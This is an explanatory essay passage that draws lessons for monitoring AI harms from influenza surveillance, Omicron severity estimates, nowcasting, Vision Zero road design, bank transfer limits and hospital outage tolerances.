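Subclade K of H3N2 influenza spread quickly in England. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports none among 91 H3N2 viruses from March to mid-May, and 156 among 179, or 87 percent, from late August to October.

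The next table shows how well ferret antibodies against three vaccine strains recognised six subclade K viruses collected in December 2025. The titres come from WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026).

| Antibodies against | Vaccine | Titre against own strain | Titres against subclade K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 (J.2) | Northern 2025–26 | 320 | 40 or less |
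| A/Sydney/1359/2024 (J.2.4) | Southern 2026 | 320 | 80 to 160 |
| A/Darwin/1415/2025 (K) | Northern 2026–27 | 640 | 320 to 1,280 |

Antibodies against the 2025–26 vaccine strain had to be at least eight times as concentrated to stop subclade K as to stop that strain. The strain WHO chose in September was a closer match, and the one it chose the following February was closer still. But people in the northern hemisphere had to wait for a vaccine based on subclade K until about 15 months after CDC identified it.

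### Using patients who don't have flu

Comparing flu rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people can be misleading because people who get vaccinated may also be quicker to see a doctor. The test-negative design reduces this problem by including only patients who sought care for a respiratory illness and took a flu test. The table uses CDC counts for children treated as outpatients in one US network in 2025–26.

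| | Has flu | Doesn't have flu |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 149 | 485 |
| Unvaccinated | 580 | 1,082 |

Among the children with flu, there were 149 ÷ 580 = 0.257 vaccinated children for every unvaccinated one. Among the others, there were 485 ÷ 1,082 = 0.448. The effectiveness of the vaccine is therefore

1 − 0.257/0.448 = 0.43

or 43 percent. After adjusting for age, region and date, CDC estimated 41 percent, with an interval of 25 to 53 percent.

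The children without flu show how common vaccination is among families who take a sick child to a doctor. Like the passengers in Evans's seat belt study, they stand in for exposure that nobody measured directly.

The method works only if the flu vaccine doesn't affect the risk of the other illnesses. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, also excluded patients who tested positive for COVID-19. People who skip one vaccine often skip the other, so including COVID-19 patients would have lowered the flu vaccination rate in the comparison group and made the flu vaccine look less effective.

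### How well did the mismatched vaccine work?

The table gives the range of estimates by age, for outpatients and hospital patients together. It includes imprecise estimates. The US figures cover all influenza, and the others cover only influenza A.

| Where and when | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, to early November 2025 | 72–75% | 32–39% | 32–39% |
| Nine European studies, to January 2026 | 47–72% | 2–44% | 25–45% |
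| United States, to February 2026 | 14–48% | 24–36% | 30–41% |

The lowest US estimate of vaccine effectiveness in children, 14 percent, comes from a network with only 289 flu cases in that age group, and its interval runs from −20 to 39 percent. CDC's headline range for children's outpatient visits, 38 to 41 percent, excludes this estimate. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* found an effectiveness of 23.5 percent in Beijing.

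A badly matched vaccine therefore still prevented very roughly a third of the flu cases that would have sent vaccinated adults to a doctor or hospital, and probably a larger share in children. Lucaccioni and colleagues found that it worked about as well against H3N2 as vaccines had in earlier seasons, or slightly better. The English estimates used data from the first five weeks of the season and came out 18 days later. They may have been slightly too high, because people had only just been vaccinated. Where the European studies had both early and later estimates for influenza A, the later ones were consistently lower, mostly by seven percentage points or less.

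The ferret tests correctly showed that the virus had changed, but they poorly predicted how much protection people would lose. Slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit show that only 2 percent of the H3N2 viruses tested in the United States resembled the vaccine strain, compared with 98 percent of the H1N1 viruses. Yet in most of the European studies, the vaccine was 38 to 50 percent effective against H3N2 and only 25 to 35 percent effective against H1N1.

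The difference may be partly because people, unlike the laboratory ferrets, have had flu and flu vaccines before. Many adults in these studies also received enhanced vaccines, and most vaccinated British children had a nasal spray that may protect against a wider range of strains. Lucaccioni and colleagues conclude that researchers need to re-examine how well ferret tests predict protection.

The alarm about subclade K also turned out to be somewhat exaggerated. *How bad will the upcoming flu season be?* (Geddes, 2026) reports that the season started unusually early in parts of Europe but wasn't uniformly more severe than previous ones. Even so, CDC estimated that flu had caused at least 24,000 deaths in the United States by May 2026, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026).

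### Six weeks of Omicron

Scientists learned much faster about Omicron, a variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The table shows the number of days since the earliest confirmed sample that WHO knew of when it named the variant.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | A clinic in South Africa takes the sample | 0 |
| 24 November | South Africa reports the variant to WHO | 15 |
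| 26 November | WHO names it Omicron | 17 |
| By 10 December | British officials estimate that cases are doubling every two to three days | 31 |
| 14 December | Discovery Health, a South African insurer, estimates that adults are 29 percent less likely to need hospital care than in the country's first wave | 35 |
| 16 December | Imperial College London finds no evidence that Omicron is milder than Delta, the previous main variant | 37 |
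| 22 December | Imperial estimates a 40 to 45 percent lower risk of an overnight hospital stay than with Delta | 43 |

Omicron's growth was the easiest thing to measure. By luck, a common test for three of the virus's genes failed to find one of them in most Omicron samples, so laboratories could count probable cases without sequencing. They could also track Omicron's share of positive tests, which is fairly reliable even when most infections go undetected, as long as testing misses about the same proportion of each variant's infections.

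Severity took longer to estimate because people fall seriously ill days or weeks after infection. Suppose people die 15 days after diagnosis on average, and the number of new cases doubles every three days. Today's deaths come from people diagnosed 15 days ago, when there were 2⁵ = 32 times fewer new cases. Dividing today's deaths by today's new cases would make the virus look 32 times less deadly than it is. AI harm rates can be underestimated in the same way if harm comes to light months after use while the number of users is growing.

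The first Omicron patients in South Africa were mostly young, and many people there had already had COVID-19, so mild cases there were weak evidence of how the variant would affect older people without immunity. Imperial's first analysis had too few hospital cases to detect a difference from Delta, but six more days of data were enough to detect one. In 2022 Tommy Nyberg and colleagues compared about 1.5 million English cases and found that Omicron patients were 59 percent less likely than Delta patients to be hospitalized and 69 percent less likely to die.

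Early reports that Omicron was milder were right about England, but dangerous to use as a forecast for other places. In Hong Kong, a city of 7.4 million where many older people were unvaccinated, about 9,000 people died in early 2022. A milder variant can still cause more deaths if it infects enough people, or if the people it infects are more vulnerable than those in the original data.

### Counting cases that nobody has reported yet

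Recent case counts are always incomplete. Nowcasting uses past reporting delays to estimate how many cases have already happened. If clinics normally report 60 percent of cases within a week, and have reported 120 cases that occurred a week ago, the total is probably about 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200.

In this invented example, the correction reverses the trend.

| When the cases occurred | Reported so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated total |
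|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks ago | 142 | 100% | 142 |
| Three weeks ago | 152 | 95% | 160 |
| Two weeks ago | 144 | 80% | 180 |
| One week ago | 120 | 60% | 200 |

The reported numbers suggest that the outbreak peaked three weeks ago, but cases have actually been growing by 11 to 13 percent a week.

Chance alone gives the estimate of 200 a margin of error of about 23 cases either way. A change in reporting speed can cause a larger error. If clinics were so busy that they reported only half of their cases within a week, the true number would be 240. Nowcasting also misses cases that are never reported.

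Abraham and colleagues used nowcasting for AI incidents and found average reporting delays of 17 days for deepfakes and 170 days for driverless cars. How useful nowcasting is depends on the delay. Suppose incidents with a new model occur at a steady pace for nine weeks, until its successor arrives, and reporting delays follow an exponential distribution. With the 17-day average, people would have reported 74 percent of the incidents by then, so the correction would be modest. With the 170-day average, they would have reported only 16 percent. Each report would then represent about six incidents, and the estimate would depend mostly on the assumed delays.

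### What if a country stops sharing?

Countries share seasonal flu data and samples voluntarily. In February 2025, after President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, WHO reported that CDC had stopped sending flu data to its global platforms, according to Public Citizen, a US advocacy group. The United States formally left on 22 January 2026. It had contributed more than $680 million a year to WHO, according to US government figures in CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*.

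Cooperation on flu has partly survived. CDC scientists planned to join the February 2026 strain meeting online. NPR's *Why it's a bit surprising that the U.S. is attending* (2026) quotes the US health department as saying the scientists would share surveillance data and expertise without changing the US position on withdrawal from WHO. The September meeting also went ahead, and WHO chose the same three strains as in February, according to Dall's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

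Even so, the network depends more on goodwill than it used to. CDC has also begun closing offices abroad, starting with Angola and South Sudan, according to CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors*. A new strain that first spreads in a country with little sequencing could go unnoticed for longer, which is a problem because manufacturers need six months' notice.

### Which parts does AI have?

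Virologists in Beijing and Atlanta mean the same thing by "subclade K". AI developers also name their models, but a name such as "chat-latest" can refer to different models over time, and Tesla keeps its software versions out of public crash reports. A developer could publish an identifier that changes whenever the model, its standing instructions or its tools change. Incident reports could then include it, giving investigators the version information that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

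Researchers also need to agree on what counts as a case. Mengesha and colleagues argue that standard case definitions and separate estimates of exposure carry over directly from epidemiology. They based their format for precise questions on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. If a definition is too narrow, such as one limited to teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, few records match fully and many match partly. They treat this pattern as a sign that the question may need to be broader.

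Sentinel sampling is harder to apply to AI because serious harms occur in very few conversations. In Suzhou, testing about 92 patients with flu-like illness would have been enough to find 44 infections, but finding 44 harmful conversations in the earlier chatbot example would require checking millions. OpenAI can sample on that scale, but outsiders can't. Its checks of 1.3 million conversations are probably the closest equivalent to sentinel sampling so far.

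Outsiders would do better to start with people who have already come to harm, as sentinel clinics start with people who are ill. Selected emergency departments and crisis lines could ask every tenth patient or caller whether a chatbot had played a part. Some people wouldn't know or wouldn't say, and a "yes" wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, but the sample wouldn't depend on which cases journalists chose to cover.

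The test-negative design could also help where companies don't publish exposure. In the earlier invented example, two software versions each had 60 crashes, but the new version had covered a third of the distance. Suppose cars running the old version were also hit from behind 120 times while standing still, and cars running the new version 40 times. The software can hardly affect those crashes, so they indicate how much each version was on the road.

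| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes the software might have caused | 60 | 60 |
| Hit from behind while standing still | 120 | 40 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The new version's ratio is correctly three times as high, and calculating it doesn't require mileage. It does require the version number for each crash and complete reports of both kinds of crash. Companies would therefore have to report even minor crashes in which another driver hit their car, which the 2025 version of NHTSA's order lets them leave out.

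AI developers have plenty of laboratory tests, and a test can be useful without being very accurate, as ferret antibody tests are for flu. The bigger difference between AI developers and flu researchers is that flu researchers compare their laboratory results with vaccine effectiveness every season and publish both. OpenAI has made a good start by comparing predicted and actual misbehaviour, but other developers would have to publish similar comparisons before anyone could say which tests work in general.

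AI has no agreed process for turning surveillance into action. WHO's experts, by contrast, choose flu vaccine strains every February and September, whether or not the data are complete. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the results. The authorities that receive incident reports under the Act also have no duty to combine them.

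The expert panels that Abraham and colleagues propose could help, because each phase of harm would have its own measures, from early-warning monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting. In their example of what happens without such a panel, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported this as a study's finding. A panel with agreed standards would give journalists and governments a better source, although its judgements would still depend on the quality of its data.

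### Where the analogy breaks down

Flu viruses mutate at random, and natural selection favours mutations that evade people's antibodies. Because a virus can't plan, WHO can publish next year's vaccine strains without helping it adapt to them. But if a bank publishes exactly what its fraud detector looks for, criminals can change their methods. Surveillance of deliberate misuse therefore can't always be as open as surveillance of flu.

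Anyone with a sample and a sequencing machine can read a virus's genes, so a government can't easily hide a new strain once travellers carry it abroad, but outsiders usually can't inspect the model behind a chatbot. A new flu strain inherits nearly all of its genome from its parent, so subclade K's seven additional mutations gave virologists specific places to look. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of changes for a retrained model, even with access to its weights.

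Most AI harm doesn't spread from person to person. One patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice doesn't cause the next case, so models of contagion would help little. Methods of attack are an exception, because people copy them. When somebody posts a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safeguards, its share of all detected attempts to get around them could show how fast it is spreading, much as Omicron's share of positive tests did.

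In other ways, AI should be easier to monitor than a virus. Virologists have to discover each new strain in samples from people who are already ill, whereas a developer knows when it changes a model and can test the new version, and give outside researchers access to it, before release. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can also switch back to the previous version within days, while people in the northern hemisphere waited 15 months for a vaccine based on subclade K.

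## Can safety be designed without waiting for crash data?

Road designers can improve a road before anyone has died on it. Those who use the Safe System approach start from how much force a human body can survive. They assume that people will make mistakes, and try to keep the forces in any foreseeable crash below that limit. They have an advantage over flu vaccine makers, because the human body changes very little while the virus changes every year.

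### Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries in road traffic, with no deadline. Road users still have to obey the rules, but the people who design and run the system are ultimately responsible for its safety. If road users break the rules because they don't know them, don't accept them or can't follow them, the designers have to take further steps to protect them.

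This policy puts preventing severe crashes ahead of preventing crashes in general. Tingvall and Haworth explain in *Vision Zero* (1999) that a safe junction may have more crashes than a dangerous one, as long as none of them can seriously hurt anybody.

Speed matters so much because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed (*E* = ½*mv*²). A car at 50 km/h has about 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h. A car is so much heavier than a pedestrian that it hardly slows when it hits one, and the impact accelerates the person to roughly the car's speed. For a 75-kilogram person, that takes about 2,600 joules at 30 km/h and 7,200 joules at 50 km/h, the same energy they would gain by falling 3.5 and 9.8 metres.

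Higher speed also makes a crash more likely. If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops within 13.3 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres before the driver starts to brake, so it would hit a child 13.5 metres away at full speed.

Tingvall and Haworth derived a maximum speed for each type of collision that a road allows.

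| What can happen on the road | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| A car can hit a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car can hit the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Two cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side impacts nor head-on collisions are possible | 100 km/h or more |

The limit is lower for side impacts than for head-on collisions because a car's door protects people much less than its front does. All the limits are based on well-designed cars in which everyone wears a seat belt. If a government wants traffic to go faster, it can prevent the type of collision that sets the limit, for example by building a footbridge or a barrier between oncoming lanes.

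Engineers can compare any road with this table by looking at its speed, junctions, roadsides and lane separation. Tingvall and Haworth proposed such ratings as an alternative to looking for places where crashes had already happened. Where crashes are rare, recent history at one spot is a poor guide to its long-term risk, as iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* points out. (iRAP is a charity that rates roads for safety.)

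### Why early risk curves were too high

The limit for pedestrians is based on risk curves, which show the probability of death or injury at each impact speed. Rosén, Stigson and Sander's *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* found that every paper written before 2000 overestimated the risk of death because their data heavily overrepresented severe and fatal injuries.

Suppose 10 of every 100 pedestrians hit by cars die, but investigators mostly go to serious crashes, so 3 of the 20 pedestrians in their sample died. The risk of death then looks like 15 percent instead of 10. Researchers can correct this by giving each death a weight of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and each survivor a weight of 0.90/0.85, or 1.06.

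The next table compares three estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death. The oldest comes from NHTSA's *Literature Review on Vehicle Travel Speeds and Pedestrian Injuries*. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of pedestrian deaths from several countries. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 recent American crashes and corrected for the overrepresentation of severe ones. The last two columns are derived from the curves published in these two later papers.

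| Impact speed | Older NHTSA estimate | Hussain and colleagues | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 80% | 64% | 39% |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | Nearly 100% | 90% | 82% |

Hussain and colleagues found that each additional km/h raises the odds of death by 11 percent. They estimated the risk of death at 5 percent at 30 km/h and nearly 30 percent at 50 km/h. Death is therefore about six times as likely at the higher speed, which carries 2.8 times the energy. These estimates may be too high because most of the studies they pooled did not correct for biased sampling.

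The lower death risks don't justify a higher speed limit, because Vision Zero also covers serious injuries. Researchers usually call a speed safe if no more than 10 percent of collisions at that speed kill or seriously injure someone. They don't use zero because there are too few injuries at low speeds to estimate small risks reliably, and because people can break bones just by falling over. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk reached 10 percent at 24 km/h. A German study found that it did so at 29 km/h, according to *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity. The 30 km/h limit is therefore about right or slightly too high, even though the early curves exaggerated the risk of death.

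### What stays the same when cars change

The limits for people inside cars are much less certain. The Road Safety Foundation describes three studies of head-on collisions that used the 10 percent threshold. For two similar cars, one study put the safe speed at about 30 km/h for each car, another at 56 km/h, and a third, which covered only modern cars with good crash ratings, at 70 km/h or more. The studies differed in which crashes they counted and in the cars involved.

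A body can tolerate a certain deceleration, and the car determines what speed that corresponds to. Rearranging the formula for De Haven's falls gives the highest survivable speed, where *a* is the greatest deceleration a person can survive and *d* is the distance over which the car's front, the belt and the air bag stop them:

*v* = √(2*ad*)

Carmakers can't change *a*, which is about the same for people today as it was in 1942, but they can increase the stopping distance, *d*. Making it 20 percent longer raises the survivable speed by about 10 percent.

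Injury tolerance varies from person to person. Mackay's *The Evolution of Accident Research* notes that the injury limits in crash tests come mainly from experiments on dead bodies and largely leave out differences in age, sex and build among living people. In the German data, a 37-year-old motorcyclist who collided with a car had a 10 percent risk of serious injury at a closing speed of 48 km/h. A 65-year-old had the same risk at about 30 km/h.

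New vehicles can also be more dangerous to the people they hit. The SUV share of American passenger vehicles grew from 30 to 57 percent between 2010 and 2023, and tall fronts strike pedestrians higher on the body. Monfort and Mueller calculated the risk of serious injury or death for a car and a pickup truck of typical height.

| Impact speed | Car | Pickup truck |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h | 9% | 11% |
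| 56 km/h | 52% | 91% |

The risk reaches 10 percent at 25 km/h for the car and 23 km/h for the pickup, so a low speed limit protects people almost equally well from either. On a faster street, a harm rate measured when most vehicles were low would be badly out of date once most were tall.

The Safe System still depends on harm data, because the risk curves come from investigations of real crashes. But researchers can combine data on crashes from many places and years, since human bodies are similar everywhere. They can then apply the curves to a new road that has no crash record.

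### Barriers and roundabouts

Crash records are still needed to find out whether a design works. Sweden's best-known test of the approach began on its 13-metre-wide country roads. In the 1990s, almost 100 people a year died on about 3,700 kilometres of these roads, according to *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers* by VTI, Sweden's road and transport research institute. That was nearly a quarter of all deaths on the national road network. Most of the deaths happened when cars ran off the road or into oncoming traffic.

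Engineers turned many of these roads into "2+1" roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other. The extra lane alternates between directions so that everyone can overtake, and a cable barrier separates opposing traffic. According to *Median Barriers*, a page from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), many people were sceptical when the first barrier went up in 1998. The engineers had chosen a stretch of road with many past deaths, so even here they used crash history to decide where to start.

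Vadeby reports in *Results* that deaths on the converted roads fell by 77 percent, but the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Drivers still made mistakes and often hit the cable barrier, but they no longer hit oncoming traffic. On roads with a 90 km/h limit, deaths and serious injuries were 62 to 63 percent below the normal rate. On similar roads with painted lines instead of a barrier, the reduction was only 31 percent, so the barrier seems to account for about half of the benefit.

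Results like these can overstate the benefit if engineers choose roads that have just had an unusually bad few years, because deaths there would probably have fallen anyway. VTI corrected for this in a later study of narrower 2+1 roads, and the results changed very little. Trafikverket (2019) also reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury fell by 40 to 50 percent on these roads, although some people had feared that the cables would injure riders.

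Roundabouts work in a similar way. At a crossroads with traffic lights, a driver who misses a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed. A roundabout makes everyone slow down, and cars that do collide usually meet at a shallow angle. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), which pooled 44 studies, found about 65 percent fewer fatal crashes and 40 percent fewer injury crashes after junctions were converted to roundabouts. It found no clear change in crashes that only damaged property.

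Jensen, in *Safety effects of converting intersections to roundabouts*, found an even larger fall in deaths, 87 percent, at 332 converted junctions in Denmark. That figure is imprecise because the study included only 57 deaths. Total crashes fell 27 percent.

### Did Vision Zero make whole countries safer?

As in the United States, falling national death rates are weak evidence for any one policy. Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the EU in 2024, at 20 per million people compared with an average of 44, according to the European Commission's *EU road fatalities decrease by 2.2% in 2024* (2026). But Sweden already had some of the safest roads in Europe before 1997.

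Traffic deaths in other rich countries fell about as much as in Sweden over the long run. Elvik (2016), in *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?*, reports that deaths fell by 80 percent in Sweden between 1970 and 2015. They fell by 78 percent in Britain between 1972 and 2013, although Britain had no national Vision Zero policy.

Elvik lists 31 factors that affect road deaths in Norway, from snow depth to the age of cars, but researchers have fewer than 50 years of annual figures to separate their effects. Many of the factors also changed steadily over that period. In one of Elvik's models, a 1 percent increase in driving appears to reduce deaths by about 0.6 percent, but only because driving increased while roads and cars became safer. The apparent benefit disappears once the model includes the year.

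Norway adopted its own Vision Zero around the turn of the century, and road deaths there fell by 69 percent between 2000 and 2019 (Elvik and Høye, *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, 2022). Elvik and Nævestad think it highly likely that the Safe System approach contributed, but acknowledge that their models can't prove it (*Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*).

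### Is zero the wrong goal?

Vision Zero's supporters hold that society must never trade life and health for other benefits. Rune Elvik objected in 1999 that money spent making roads ever safer cannot be used to prevent other deaths, so total mortality could rise.

This conflict hardly arises for the best designs. iRAP expects the benefits of 2+1 roads with barriers to be three to six times the costs in most of the countries where it has recommended them. But the cost of preventing one death or serious injury ranges from about $3,200 in India to $229,000 in Australia. A government with a limited budget still has to compare costs, and the principle that life is beyond price doesn't help it choose between two ways of saving lives.

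The loss of mobility also varies a lot. On 2+1 roads with a 90 km/h limit, average speeds rose by about 2 km/h, although the roads could carry about 15 percent less traffic at busy times. Following the tolerance limits strictly on every road would reduce mobility far more. The Road Safety Foundation recommends 30 mph where cars can collide head-on and 20 mph where they can collide with heavy lorries, while most British country roads have a limit of 60 mph.

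In practice, Sweden weighed safety against travel time, the environment and regional differences when it reviewed its rural speed limits in 2008. Vadeby found that lowering limits from 90 to 80 km/h saved about 14 lives a year, while raising some motorway limits from 110 to 120 km/h led to about 15 more serious injuries a year. Those motorways had no oncoming traffic and no crossroads, so they met the conditions in Tingvall and Haworth's table. The extra injuries illustrate why designers need to keep checking crash records.

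Critics also call zero unreachable, and they are probably right. Even if every collision happened at a speed that meets the 10 percent threshold, some people would die. But a goal can be useful even if it can't be fully achieved. Police forces don't aim for an optimal number of murders, although nobody expects them to prevent every one. The goal is harmful mainly if it leads officials to ignore cost, or the public to think that a road built to the standard is perfectly safe.

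### What changes slowly when AI changes quickly?

For AI harm, the closest counterparts to the body's tolerance are limits on what people and organisations can absorb. A household can lose only so much money before it can't pay the rent, and a hospital can treat patients safely for only so long without its computers. These limits don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Some steps that attackers must take also change slowly. A fraudster can use any chatbot to write to the victim or any program to clone a voice, but still has to get the money out of a bank account.

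Several writers on AI policy have proposed defences of this kind. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes harder as more developers can build them. Society should therefore also reduce the harm that a given capability causes once it is widely available. They sort the options into three groups:

- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use less likely.
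- **Defence** stops a harmful use from doing its initial damage.
- **Remedy** limits the damage that follows.

The groups resemble the three phases of the Haddon matrix. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that resilience should be at the centre of AI policy. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. Email filters, browsers and other defences closer to the victim are better placed to stop the attack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner writes that a dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and spreads later. She suggests using the time in between to strengthen defences.

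These proposals identify places to intervene but mostly don't set a limit on harm the way Tingvall and Haworth did with speed. Designers can set such a limit for bank transfers, for example.

### A speed limit for money

Suppose a woman has £30,000 in savings, and a fraudster persuades her to send it to a new account. Her bank allows transfers of at most *L* pounds a day to new recipients, and holds each one for *D* days, during which she can cancel it. If she realises what has happened after *T* days, the most she can lose is about

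*L* × (*T* − *D*)

or her whole savings, if that is less. In the table, the limit is £1,000 a day and the hold lasts one day.

| When she realises | Loss without a limit | Loss with the limit | Loss with the limit and the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | £30,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| After 3 days | £30,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| After 2 weeks | £30,000 | £14,000 | £13,000 |
| After 2 months | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

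The calculation is the same whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, a chatbot or an ordinary phone call, so the bank could set the limit without any data on AI fraud.

AI could still increase total harm in two ways. It could help fraudsters reach more people, since the limit caps the loss per victim but not the number of victims. It could also help them deceive each victim for longer, which increases *T*. The last row of the table shows that a daily limit gives little protection against a fake romance or investment that goes on for months. Some fraudsters may also switch to cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

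Some countries already have similar rules. Since October 2025, major banks in Singapore have applied one to accounts holding at least S$50,000. If an online transfer would take more than half the money out of the account within a day, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours. This ties the limit to what the customer can afford to lose. But the rule mainly gives the victim time to notice, because a patient fraudster could still take just under half of a S$200,000 account on the first day and just under half of the rest on the second, leaving about S$50,000.

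Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 extra hours, and payment companies in Britain have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 each. The sender's and the recipient's companies split the cost. Like Vision Zero, the reimbursement rule makes the people who run the system responsible when its users make predictable mistakes.

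It is too early to say how well these measures work. According to the banking trade body UK Finance, losses to such scams in Britain rose 12 percent from a year earlier to £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, while the number of cases fell 8 percent. The delays may have prevented some losses, but these totals can't show how many, because the scams were also changing. A bank could get much better evidence by giving randomly chosen customers a longer hold and comparing their losses and complaints with everyone else's.

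The main drawback is inconvenience to honest customers. Suppose one in 10,000 payments to new recipients is fraudulent. A bank that holds them all delays 9,999 honest payments for every fraud. If it holds only the riskiest 1 percent, and these include half of the frauds, it delays 199 honest payments for every fraud it holds, but the other half of the frauds go through at once. The bank also depends on a fraud detector, which criminals can learn to evade. A fixed limit is cruder but stays valid for longer, and banks can make it less inconvenient by letting customers arrange large payments, such as a house deposit, a few days in advance.

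### Hospitals without computers

The same reasoning applies to attacks that shut down essential services. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The service shut down its systems, staff went back to pen and paper, and restoring all the servers took about four months.

How long a hospital can work safely on paper depends on its staff, printed records and laboratories, not on whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. A hospital could set a maximum outage for each service, perhaps an hour for emergency blood tests and a week for routine appointments, and then switch the computers off in a drill to see whether it can cope.

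Financial regulators in Britain already have such a rule. Banks and insurers must assume disruption will happen and set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption each important service can withstand. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. As with speed limits, people still have to check the numbers against experience. If patients were harmed during an outage shorter than the hospital had planned for, its limit would be wrong.

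### Harms with no known limit

Nobody knows how much persuasion or emotional dependence a person can tolerate. A pedestrian is injured within moments of a measurable impact, but a chatbot's influence may build up over months and mix with that of friends, news and illness. The same conversation might comfort one person and make another more isolated. Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm, since changing someone's mind with a good argument isn't an injury.

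Legislators have set some limits anyway. New York law requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Three hours is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't come from a risk curve. That interval may be far too long for a distressed teenager, and the reminders may be pointless for most adults.

Research so far hasn't produced a better number. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. To find a tolerance limit, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of use and follow them for much longer. It would be unethical to continue until the most vulnerable came to harm.

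Companies can still reduce these risks, for example by ending open-ended chats for teenagers, as Character.AI did. But without a known limit, they can't calculate in advance how much reduction is enough, so they need to keep measuring what happens to people who use each new version.
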